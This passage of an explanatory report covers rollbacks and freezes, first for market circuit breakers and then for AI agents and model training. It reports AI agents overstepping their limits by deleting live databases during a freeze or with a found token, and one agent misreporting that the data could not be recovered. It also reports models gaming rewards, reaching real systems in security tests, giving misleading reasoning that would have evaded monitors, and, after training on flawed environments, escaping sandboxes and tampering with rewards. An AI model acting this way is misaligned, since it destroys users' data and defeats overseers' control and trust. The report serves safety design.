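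Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, is more doubtful. He told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the data showed "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index neared the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. If he is right, the halts were false alarms, because the index had fallen far enough to trigger them while trading was still working.

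### China's four-day rule

China introduced its own circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its stock market. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%.

An early draft of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that the index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule. After the first halt, its loss grew from 5% to 7% in only seven minutes. On 7 January the index reached both thresholds again, and the whole trading session lasted about half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

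*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information. Suspending the rule was a quick and simple rollback, since the regulator only had to return to trading without market-wide halts, but it could not reverse the sales investors had rushed to make on those two days.

### Why a halt may attract the price

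One explanation for China's experience is the "magnet effect", in which investors sell faster as a halt approaches to avoid being unable to sell during it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) studies this effect with a mathematical model and data from US futures.

The draft's model has two groups of investors who disagree about how fast a company's dividend will grow. The optimists borrow money to buy extra shares. While the market is open, they can sell some shares if the price falls, which keeps them able to repay their loans. Because they can't sell during a halt, they must stop borrowing by the time it begins, and the price has to fall far enough for the pessimists to hold the shares the optimists no longer want.

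Suppose, with invented numbers, that optimists think a share is worth $100 and pessimists think it is worth $80. In normal trading, the price is roughly the average of the two values, weighted by each group's wealth. At the moment of a halt, only the pessimists' view counts, so the price is $80. If optimists have 90% of the wealth, the price falls by about $18, from $98 to $80. If each group has half the wealth, it falls by only about $10, from $90 to $80. This explains the model's surprising result that a halt disturbs prices more when pessimists are relatively few.

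Investors who foresee this drop sell before it happens. The price therefore falls and becomes more volatile while the market is still open, which makes it more likely to reach the threshold. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much volatility matters. If prices move at random with no upward or downward trend, the probability of falling a further d percentage points at some time before the close is

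P = 2 × Φ(−d/s)

Here s is the standard deviation of the index's movement over the rest of the day, also in percentage points, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. Suppose the index is 2 points above the threshold. If s is 2, the probability of a halt is about 32%. If fear of the halt raises s to 3, it rises to about 50%.

Chen and colleagues find that a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall. It does more harm when they are trading to share risk and less when they are speculating irrationally. Even without a halt rule, people may rush to sell because they expect trouble later in the day. *Circuit breakers and market runs* shows that stopping this early selling can be beneficial, but stopping people who need to sell because of a shock now is wasteful. A regulator may be unable to tell which kind of selling is taking place.

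### The evidence from 2020

Chen and his co-authors tested the model on S&P 500 futures traded between 2013 and 2020. According to Vereckey, they found that as the market came closer to a threshold, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, further falls became more likely and trading increased. This matches the model, but large falls usually bring volatility and heavy trading even without a halt rule, so the pattern alone is not enough to show that the rule was the cause. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy also reported that prices appeared to fall faster as they approached the halts of March 2020.

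The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) reached the opposite conclusion from detailed records of trades and quotes. It found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, which is hard to reconcile with a panic to get out. The WFE's members have an interest in defending their own rules, but its evidence is more direct because it covers trading at the moments when a magnet effect should have been strongest.

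The MWCB Working Group also found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It noted that the S&P 500 fell by only 6.07% on 11 March and came within a percentage point of the 13% threshold on 16 March without reaching it. On all four days with a halt, the index fell further after trading resumed, which the group took as a sign that the 7% threshold had not drawn prices towards it. This last argument is weak because the magnet effect concerns what happens before a halt, and bad news can push prices down afterwards regardless.

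The four halts also provide limited evidence about how people sell as the market nears the threshold, because three came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second. On those three mornings, futures had already fallen by their overnight limit of 5%. Investors who feared a halt could have queued their sales before the opening, when fear of a halt is hard to distinguish from fear of the virus. The market approached the 7% threshold gradually on only one day, 18 March, when it took about two hours.

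The model also assumes a harsher rule than the one the US applied, because its market closes for the rest of the day once the price reaches the threshold. This resembles China's 7% threshold and the US threshold of 20%, which has never been triggered. An investor who faces only a 15-minute halt has much less reason to rush to sell before it. The evidence from 2020 therefore suggests that short halts at widely spaced thresholds cause little or no magnet effect, but it provides almost no information about thresholds that close the market for the day.

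### How far apart thresholds should be

China's two thresholds were only 2 percentage points apart. The US had made a similar mistake, as the MWCB Working Group recounts. On 27 October 1997, a 350-point fall in the Dow stopped trading for half an hour. After trading resumed, the index took 24 minutes to reach the second threshold, a 550-point fall, and the market closed for the day.

| Rule | First threshold | Second threshold | Gap | What happened after the first halt |
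|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, October 1997 | 4.5% | 7.1% | 2.6 points | The second halt came 24 minutes after reopening |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 2 points | The second halt came 7 minutes after reopening |
| US, March 2020 | 7% | 13% | 6 points | The index never reached the second threshold |

A small gap between thresholds is risky even without a magnet effect. On a turbulent day with s equal to 3, the formula gives a 50% probability that the market will fall another 2 points, but less than 5% that it will fall another 6. Real markets fall sharply more often than the formula assumes, so both figures are probably too low. In the US in 1997 and in China, the second threshold also closed the market for the day, so investors coming out of the first halt had a strong reason to sell while they could. The threshold for the most severe action should be the furthest from the first, as in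 the current US rule, where the market must fall 13 points beyond the first halt before it closes for the day.

The first threshold also has to suit the market's normal movements. In 1988 the US set it at 250 points, which was then a fall of 12%. As the Dow rose, 250 points became a fall of less than 4% by early 1997. The exchanges raised the threshold to 350 points, or 5.4%, but by October the Dow's further rise had reduced that to 4.5%. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The rule had unintentionally become stricter, and in 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages.

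Percentage triggers don't solve the problem if volatility changes. When it rises, they can act so often that they provide little information about whether anything is unusual. South Korea's exchange halts trading when its main index, the KOSPI, has been down more than 8% for over a minute (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026). On 6 November 2026 the exchange used a circuit breaker for the tenth time that year, after investors began to fear that construction of AI data centres would slow (The Korea Times, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026). A milder measure, the "sidecar", temporarily restricts trading by computer programs. It had taken effect on the KOSPI 43 times by late July, compared with 26 times during the 2008 financial crisis. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports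 that prices often kept falling afterwards until they set off a full halt.

Regulators who rely on past data to choose a threshold may set it too tight. Chen and colleagues warn that if a magnet effect exists, prices will reach the threshold more often once the rule is in force than earlier records suggest. One remedy is to start with a loose, temporary rule and collect data under it. US exchanges proposed this in 2026 for overnight trading, through the LULD Plan, which limits how far the price of an individual share can move. They would begin with limits of about 20% in either direction and use what they learn to design a permanent version. Designers should also check how separate triggers interact. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that, on one measure, the pull of a share's own price ceiling grew six-fold as the market came within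 3% of a general halt, though it studied only a small group of shares.

### How long a halt should last

When US shares fall far enough to trigger the first halt, trading now stops for 15 minutes, down from an hour in 1988. Faster technology made the shorter halt possible, and the magnet effect is another reason for it, since investors have less to fear from a shorter wait. But the halt must still be long enough for buyers to learn what happened and place orders. After the halts of March 2020, some shares in the S&P 500 needed up to 15 minutes more to reopen. CME has since begun reopening its futures five minutes before shares resume trading, to give investors a reference price.

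These halts end at a fixed time, whether or not anyone has shown that the market is calm. That is sensible for a halt meant to give people time to think. If trading resumed only after officials were satisfied, investors would not know how long they might be unable to sell, and they would have more reason to sell early. A freeze meant to contain a fault should instead last until there is evidence of a repair. If Knight had disconnected SMARS and switched it back on after 15 minutes, Power Peg would have resumed sending orders.

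### Whether to publish the trigger

Investors can anticipate a halt only if they know roughly when it will come, which is an argument for keeping the rules secret. Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, found that when economic news set off an automatic halt in S&P 500 futures, prices tended to overshoot the level that the news justified. They argue that regulators must weigh the appeal of simple, transparent rules against such distortions and the bad incentives they create.

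If the threshold were secret, investors would still try to guess it, and anyone who learned it could profit at the others' expense. Exchanges would find it harder to coordinate. On each of the four days in March 2020, they opened a joint call before the index had fallen 7%, which they could do because everyone knew the rule. A secret threshold would also be easier to change after a bad result without anyone noticing.

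It is usually better to publish the trigger and make anticipating it less worthwhile, by setting thresholds far apart and keeping the first halts short. Using a different signal may also help. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* calculates that tying a halt to a set level of volatility, instead of a price, weakens the magnet effect. Chen suggests looking for direct evidence that trading has become disorderly. Investors would find either signal harder to predict, but officials would have to decide what counts as disorder, whereas under the present rule nobody can dispute whether the index has fallen by 7%.

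Keeping the limit secret would not have helped Knight, because a faulty router cannot anticipate a limit. The problem arises when people subject to a trigger can act before it takes effect. Under an error budget like the one in Thurgood's policy, for example, developers who see that the budget is nearly exhausted may rush out a risky update before the freeze begins. A company could discourage this by requiring stricter checks as the budget runs down.

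## Undoing an AI agent's actions: the Replit database deletion

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was making an app on Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs that users describe in ordinary language. The app was for SaaStr, the community he runs for people who build software businesses. Lemkin declared a freeze, but it was not connected to anything that could stop the agent, just as Knight Capital's position limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. During the freeze the agent deleted the app's live database, then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered.

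### A freeze that was only an instruction

The database held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had instructed the agent eleven times, in capital letters, to make no changes. A file of standing instructions also required the agent to show him each change and wait for permission. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports from his screenshots that the agent ran a database command without permission after the database appeared empty. The agent's explanation was that it had "panicked", but a model produces such explanations as it produces any other text, so this is weak evidence of the cause.

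The command worked because Replit used one database for both testing and live data, which SaaStr admits it had never considered. The freeze existed only as text in the model's input, and nothing in Replit's systems blocked the agent's commands during the freeze.

Lemkin got the data back by trying the rollback anyway. In May, Replit (2025) had announced a way to preview an app's earlier checkpoints, and The Stack pointed out that the company's quick-start guide described a rollback that included database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such an answer. Companies should keep recovery instructions that people can follow without the agent, since the agent that caused the damage may give bad advice on repairing it.

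### What Replit changed

Within 72 hours Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for testing and live use, a better restore function and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation. New apps got the separate databases first, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

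Replit now blocks the agent from modifying the live database. However, when a user publishes an app, Replit updates the live database with any structural changes the agent made to the test database, including deleted columns and tables. A mistaken deletion can therefore still affect live data if the user doesn't notice it before publishing. Replit also says that an app may use a database the user connected independently. The block would not protect that database.

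SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases protects the data, but the agent can still change the app's code. To enforce a complete freeze, Replit would have to stop the agent from editing code, changing data and publishing until a person restored its access.

### PocketOS and the missing backups

On 24 April 2026 another agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, who founded PocketOS, gives the company's side of the story in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane had set the agent a routine task in a test environment, where it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway,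 the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds and used an access token that the agent had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete live data.

Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared too. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. The next day was a Saturday, and customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payments, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

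Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The company also keeps separate disaster backups at another site. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab adds that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. But customers get little use from a backup on the first day if they can't find or restore it themselves.

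Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could cancel them, but its API deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. The delay protects data whether a person, an agent or a faulty program sends the command, if somebody notices within 48 hours.

### Instructions and permissions

Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". Both deletions support him, but they don't show how often agents follow instructions, because people rarely report a freeze that worked. Even rare failures matter when agents take many actions. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking an instruction on each action, the probability of at least one breach over a thousand actions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Permissions that exclude the live database block every attempt to access it.

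Permissions also fail if they are broader than the task requires. Crane complained that every Railway token gave full control. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but admitted that Railway did not make the choice obvious. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* proposes giving an agent only the permissions shared by every person and program in the chain that gave it the task. Each permission would expire and be tied to that chain, so another agent should not be able to use a token it happened to find.

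The safest place to enforce a limit is the service that holds the data, because every command has to pass through it. When Prisma, which makes database software, detects an AI agent, it refuses the most destructive commands until a person consents. That wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because its agent sent the command straight to Railway.

A freeze enforced by permissions is less convenient than an instruction because the agent can't make even a harmless correction until a person lifts the freeze. Instructions are still useful for things permissions can't express, such as a preference for simple code, but they should not be the only protection for critical data.

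### Restoring data without losing later work

Databases offer two main ways to restore data. A snapshot is a copy made at one moment. Railway, for example, makes daily backups and keeps them for six days, according to its *Backups*. A company whose database is deleted just before the next backup loses almost a full day of data. A transaction log records every change in order. Starting from a snapshot, the database can repeat the logged changes up to the moment before the deletion and lose almost nothing.

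Replit's rollback worked in a similar way in 2025. Neon, the database company that supplied it, says the rollback could create a fork of the database as it stood at the exact time of a checkpoint, without copying all the data. The user could then inspect the old version before restoring it. Neon advises taking snapshots at the start of each agent session and before any change to a database's structure.

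These methods work only while the history lasts. Replit's *Data recovery* gives users of its Core plan seven days to restore a live database, so they can't use this method to fix an error they discover on the eighth day. The history must also be inaccessible to any credential that can delete the data, or a company may lose both at once, as Crane thought he had.

Restoring an old version can also destroy good work. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested this with files that an agent had edited and a colleague had then changed. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the colleague's work every time. A program that compared the versions could remove the agent's edit and keep the colleague's if the agent and colleague had changed different paragraphs. If they had changed the same line, the program left the decision to a person.

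Waghmare and Sufi found a worse result in Git, a system that records successive versions of a program. If a colleague had saved a version after the agent's, the usual undo command removed the colleague's version from the history and kept the agent's. The tests were small and artificial, but they show that an undo command can reverse the wrong change. A company that tests its rollback should therefore check both that the mistake is gone and that later work survives.

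### A file edit, a payment and an email

Most databases let a program group several changes into a transaction and cancel them all until the moment it commits them. This becomes impractical if the work takes hours or days, because the transaction holds up others that need the same data. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting long transactions into a series of short ones, which they called a saga. Each short transaction takes effect immediately and has a compensating transaction that can offset it later. If the third step of a saga fails, the system compensates for the second step and then the first:

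T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁

Here T₁ and T₂ are the completed steps, and C₁ and C₂ are their compensating transactions. The result may differ from the starting point, because other people may have seen or used the data in the meantime.

The same method can apply to an agent's task. Suppose a car rental firm's agent extends a booking by two days. It changes the return date in a shared file, charges the customer $120 and emails a confirmation. An employee then discovers that the agent extended the wrong customer's booking.

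| Step | What the firm can do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| File edit | Restore the old date, keeping any later changes by colleagues | Decisions that employees made using the wrong date |
| Payment | Refund the $120 | Any card fees, and the days the customer spent without the money |
| Email | Send a correction | The customer has read the first message |

The order of the steps therefore matters. If the agent sends the email last, and the firm holds it for a few minutes while a program checks the booking, the firm can fix any error found in that time with just a refund and a corrected file. If the email goes first, the firm has to explain any error to the customer, even if it reverses the other steps.

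Rolling back the agent can cause another mistake. According to Neon, when Replit restored a checkpoint, it also reset the agent's memory to that moment. If the rental firm did the same with a checkpoint from before the payment, its agent would have no record of the charge and might make it again. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system, ACRFence, that records irreversible effects to restrict such retries. The firm needs to keep its payment records outside whatever it rolls back.

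### Deciding which actions need approval

Waghmare and Sufi sort an agent's actions into five classes by how far people can reverse them, with a suggested approval rule for each class.

| Class | What recovery requires | Example for the rental firm | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Looking up a booking | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a saved state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
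| R2, compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Charging a card that the firm can refund | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or outside organisation, or unlimited effort | Paying a supplier who must agree to return the money | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Emailing a customer | Never act without a person's authorisation |

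An action belongs in R1 only if somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or the person it acts for can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. The PocketOS deletion failed the second condition because Crane had to wait for Railway. An action with several effects takes the class of its least reversible effect. Any action the system doesn't recognise counts as R4.

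An action's class depends on the circumstances as well as the command. Deleting a test database that the agent can recreate is minor, but the same command on a live database without backups is irreversible. According to the PocketOS agent's later explanation, it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. A classification based on the agent's own assessment would have repeated that error.

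Waghmare and Sufi applied their system to recordings of agents at work. In 1,209 harmless tasks, it would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per task. A simpler rule that required approval before any action that changes something would have produced 1,895 requests, so the classes did not reduce interruptions. But the system would have paused all 29 successful attacks in which the harmful action could be identified, while the simpler rule would have paused 18. All 11 extra cases came from treating web page visits as a possible way for data to leak, which a simpler rule could also do.

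People who must approve actions in most tasks may start to approve everything, just as operators stop responding to frequent false alarms. An approved budget for R2 actions can reduce the number of requests. For example, the rental firm might let its agent charge up to $500 a day without asking, since it knows what refunding that amount would cost.

The classes also depend on judgement. Sufi reviewed the labels of 148 tools that agents can use and agreed with only 75, rating 67 tools as harder to reverse than labelled and six as easier. Most of Sufi's ratings began as suggestions from an AI system, so the review was not an independent check. Companies that adopt the classes should test whether they can reverse the actions they have placed in R1 and R2.

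### GuardedAct's score and its weakness

A numerical score can combine reversibility with the amount of damage an action might do. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built a system called GuardedAct that does this for repairs to online services. An AI model proposes several repairs, and GuardedAct tries each in a simulated copy of the service. It then calculates a "rollback confidence":

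RC = 1 − (B/B_max) × (1 − r)

B is the repair's "blast radius", an estimate of how much of the service's traffic the repair would slow down or disrupt. B_max is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the same incident. The reversibility score r runs from 0 (irreversible) to 1 (easy to reverse). GuardedAct carries out a repair automatically if RC is at least 0.6 and otherwise refers it to a person.

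Suppose five repairs each have half the largest blast radius (B/B_max = 0.5). With the values of r that Cai and colleagues estimated from 30 past recoveries, the scores are as follows.

| Repair | r | RC | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier configuration | 0.90 | 0.95 | Runs |
| Limit the rate of requests | 0.45 | 0.725 | Runs |
| Shift traffic elsewhere | 0.30 | 0.65 | Runs |
| Drain a server of its work | 0.20 | 0.60 | Runs |
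| Restart a service | 0.10 | 0.55 | Goes to a person |

In 500 trials with five kinds of fault, GuardedAct restored the service 87.4% of the time, compared with 64% when the model's repairs ran without checks. With the checks, repairs damaged 5.2% of healthy services rather than 25.6%. GuardedAct referred 35% of actions to people. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cut the damage to below 2%, but people had to review 80% of actions and the recovery rate fell to 65%. These results come from a single test application, and Cai and colleagues warn that other systems may behave differently.

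The formula has a serious weakness if designers extend it to other kinds of action, because a small blast radius can make up for irreversibility. For a wholly irreversible action, r is 0. If its blast radius is 30% of the largest, its score is 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.7, and it runs without approval. Any wholly irreversible action passes if its blast radius is at most 40% of the largest.

GuardedAct also measures the blast radius by delays and errors. Deleting a company's backups causes neither, so B would be 0 and RC would be 1, the highest score. Nobody would notice the loss until they needed the backups. None of the five repairs GuardedAct may choose deletes data, which limits the danger in its present use.

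Dividing by B_max causes another problem because each score then depends on the other proposals. Suppose a restart has a blast radius of 2, the largest of any proposal. It scores only 0.10 and goes to a person. If the model also proposes a much worse repair with a blast radius of 10, the restart scores 0.82 and runs, although it is no safer.

Designers could solve the first problem by applying the reversibility classes before the score, so that R3 and R4 actions always go to a person, however small their expected effect. The score would then apply only to actions that people know how to reverse. A fixed scale for the blast radius would solve the second problem.

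### Rolling back what an agent remembers

Many agents now keep a memory that lasts from one task to the next, which makes their mistakes harder to trace. Suppose the rental firm's agent misreads a policy and saves a note that late returns are free. Over the next month it waives 60 late fees and uses the note in a guide for new employees. Deleting the note doesn't correct the guide or the fees. The firm can find these errors only if it has recorded which memories the agent used for each action.

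Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and related subjects. It found that 269 dealt with retrieving memories and 200 with writing them, but only 27, or about 6%, offered any form of rollback, the rarest of the ten capabilities reviewed.

Even those 27 works cover three different things: restoring an agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing effects on the outside world. Ding and colleagues think the number that can undo outside effects is almost certainly lower. They describe their collection as a map of the field, not a complete count, and it consists of research, so commercial products may do better. Replit's checkpoints, for instance, save the agent's conversation along with the code and databases. But restoring an entire memory also removes whatever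 the agent has correctly learned since, and the same is true if the agent has adopted changes to its own instructions.

### How often companies withdraw agents

Rollbacks of agents may be common in business. In a survey of 2,527 senior decision makers in ten countries, Sinch (2026) reported that 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing AI agent because of a governance failure. Sinch commissioned the survey and sells communications services to businesses, as ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* notes, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

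It is unclear what the 74% is a share of. Sinch's announcement refers to all enterprises, whereas CXM's *Most Enterprises Have Had to Pull a Live AI Agent Offline* refers only to those that had deployed an agent. The second version fits better with the survey's finding that 62% of organisations currently had such agents in use. The survey also combines returning an agent to an earlier version with shutting it down, although these are very different outcomes for a company that relies on the agent.

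Among organisations with fully mature safeguards, the share rose to 81%. Companies with better monitoring may notice more faults, and some may have introduced their safeguards after a failure, so the figure doesn't mean that safeguards cause failures. A company that has never withdrawn an agent may have a reliable one, or it may not be checking for faults.

Nearly a third of organisations named exposure of customer data as the leading cause, according to CX Dive. Another 16% said they could not work out what had gone wrong, which left them little basis for deciding when to bring the agent back.

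## Anthropic's rollback and freeze of model training in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic used rollback, freeze and quarantine while its models were still in training. Companies usually withdraw an agent later, after it has gone wrong in use.

Much of that training takes place in reinforcement learning environments, each of which consists of a task, tools for working on it and a program that scores the result. For example, a model might have to repair some software and earn a reward if the software then passes a set of tests. But the model can also pass the tests without repairing anything, for instance by deleting the ones that fail. This is called reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

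### Three days of discarded training

In February Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, a model it later offered to a small group of customers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. The habit had spread from training environments that did mention one. The model also kept piling on disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty.

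These seemingly harmless habits suggest that Mythos Preview was writing for whatever scored its work. This was not unusual. OpenAI reports that, without special prompting, training checkpoints of several leading models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward.

Anthropic discarded three days of training. It returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the environments that had produced them, and resumed training. Without the changes, the model would probably have learned the same habits again. Knight Capital rolled back without removing the cause of its problem when it restored its old code but kept accepting the orders that made that code dangerous.

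Anthropic could have kept the three days of training and tried to train the habits away, but it is hard to confirm such a correction has worked. Training spreads a habit across the same weights that hold useful skills, so engineers can't easily remove it. If they penalise notes to the reviewer, the model may stop writing them but still aim its work at the grader. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) therefore recommends fixing the cause of a reward hack, such as a faulty reward, and says the company doesn't train models directly against its monitors. A correction may also wear off. In separate work on correcting models through further training, Anthropic did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Going back to an earlier checkpoint avoids both problems if the habit began after that checkpoint.

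A rollback wastes the computing time spent on the discarded days of training, delays the model while the company repeats them, and erases any useful skills the model gained in them. These losses grow with every day that a fault goes unnoticed. Anthropic did not detect reward hacking in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in its training, when a rollback would have wasted far more work.

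Anthropic gives no threshold for the February rollback and does not say who ordered it. Some faults remained after the rollback. Anthropic later said it had reduced but not eliminated the direct effects of reward hacking in Mythos Preview, though it also found that the model cheated less often than its predecessors on impossible coding problems.

### The April freeze

By spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Programs reviewed every environment before and during training, but a person had to judge each one the programs flagged.

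The company had also found that it was accidentally training some models on their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers try to avoid this because it can teach a model to hide its reasoning. The error affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, as well as the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not undo this training and doesn't know how much it changed the finished models. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, counts this as at least the second such incident in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Anthropic blames several misconfigurations and messy code that had accumulated over time, which largely supports Redwood's criticism.

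In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software so that every environment and reward must follow an agreed specification, and added technical protections against training on chains of thought. Meanwhile the people who had built the environments tested and repaired them.

A freeze helps when checking has fallen behind. Suppose reviewers can check 50 environments a week but 60 arrive. The backlog grows by 10 a week, and a four-week freeze lets the reviewers clear 200. But if nothing else changes, the backlog will grow back to 200 in another 20 weeks. Anthropic therefore also needed to use the month to rebuild its review process.

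During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. It quarantined these environments until their owners had fixed them, and required each one to pass certification again before entering another training run. Anthropic certifies its own environments, and its account does not state the pass mark.

The quarantine came too late for Mythos Preview, which customers were already using by 7 April. Removing a flawed environment protects later models, but to change what an earlier model learned from it, a company has to roll that model back or train it further.

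### Correct warnings dismissed as false alarms

Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for too long. The monitors missed other flawed environments entirely. When Anthropic tested its monitoring on known reward hacks, the monitoring detected about 90% of them, although Anthropic later clarified that it had tested only one key component of the system. One hack it did not reliably catch was a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grading model accepted it.

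Reviewers can let through more flawed environments than the monitors miss, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and the monitors flag 90 of these along with 90 sound ones. Half of the warnings are then false, so reviewers may come to expect false alarms. If they dismiss a third of the correct warnings, 30 flawed environments stay in training, in addition to the 10 that the monitors missed.

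Wrongly dismissing a warning also does more harm than wrongly quarantining an environment, because the quarantine deprives a model of one task among many for a few days, while the missed problem can affect every run that uses the environment. Reviewers should therefore need evidence to dismiss a warning. Anthropic says it is tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings and expects to work more with the environments' owners to make the monitors more precise. The owners know their environments best, but they also want them back in use, so they should not make the final decision.

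Efroni warns that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable. His solution is to build detectable hacks into test tasks so that a program can count how often models use them. Anthropic could test its reviewers similarly, by giving them some environments with known flaws and counting how many warnings they dismiss.

### The summer pause

In July and August 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that Claude models had reached real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic then paused part of its testing and training, as OpenAI also did after its own incident. Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*) that it had paused the training to give itself time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models run.

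| What Anthropic paused | Condition for restarting | Status on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models by outside partners | The partner commits to sealed and verified sandboxes, written limits for the model and live monitoring | Resumed |
| Its own cybersecurity tests | A live monitor that blocks attempts to escape, a review of recent tests and stronger isolation for high-risk tests | Resumed after a brief pause |
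| Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | A version of the live monitor adapted for training | Most training resumed after several weeks |
| The remaining high-risk environments | A manual review or an updated monitor, depending on the environment | Still paused |

Anthropic says it adapted the monitor for training so as not to give models an incentive to evade it.

The exit conditions mostly require safeguards to exist, which is easier to check than whether they work well enough. Anthropic later assessed the incidents and found that its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But another set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the most serious case because that reasoning was misleading. An exit condition that depends on a monitor should therefore include a minimum score on a test that the monitor's developers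 have not seen.

Anthropic had used exit conditions more systematically in the spring, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. It set strict criteria for each team to meet before returning to its earlier work, and most had met them by early summer. In both cases the company itself judged whether it had met the conditions. It has since given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to investigate the incidents, but that review is separate from the decisions to resume.

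### An experiment with 80 flawed environments

Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments to find out how they could affect it. All 80 were real environments where a model had cheated during an earlier training run or reviewers had found that a model could cheat. The company then tested the model in simulated scenarios, in which another AI model generated the outcome of every action.

The model strongly pursued high scores, even by harmful means. It broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated systems, tampered with its own reward, and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity scenarios on the version of the model from before this training and on several of Anthropic's public models. None misbehaved to the same degree.

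The comparison with the earlier version is strong evidence that concentrated training on flawed environments can make a model much more dangerous, but it does not show what share of the environments must be flawed. Just over 10% of Anthropic's production environments had problems, and some of those were merely broken. If a model becomes dangerous only when most of its environments reward cheating, a quarantine that misses a few will still work. If 2% is enough, the warnings that reviewers dismissed could be serious. Anthropic could test this by training models on mixtures with different shares of flawed environments. It could also separate the effect of the flaws from that of the extra training by training another model for the same amount on repaired versions of the 80 environments.

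Other research has had mixed results. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in its production environments also became misaligned in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, looked for the same effect outside Anthropic's systems and found some of it. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models trained only by reinforcement learning cheated without becoming severely misaligned. In its 2025 study, Anthropic had also trained its models on synthetic documents, which may explain part of the difference.

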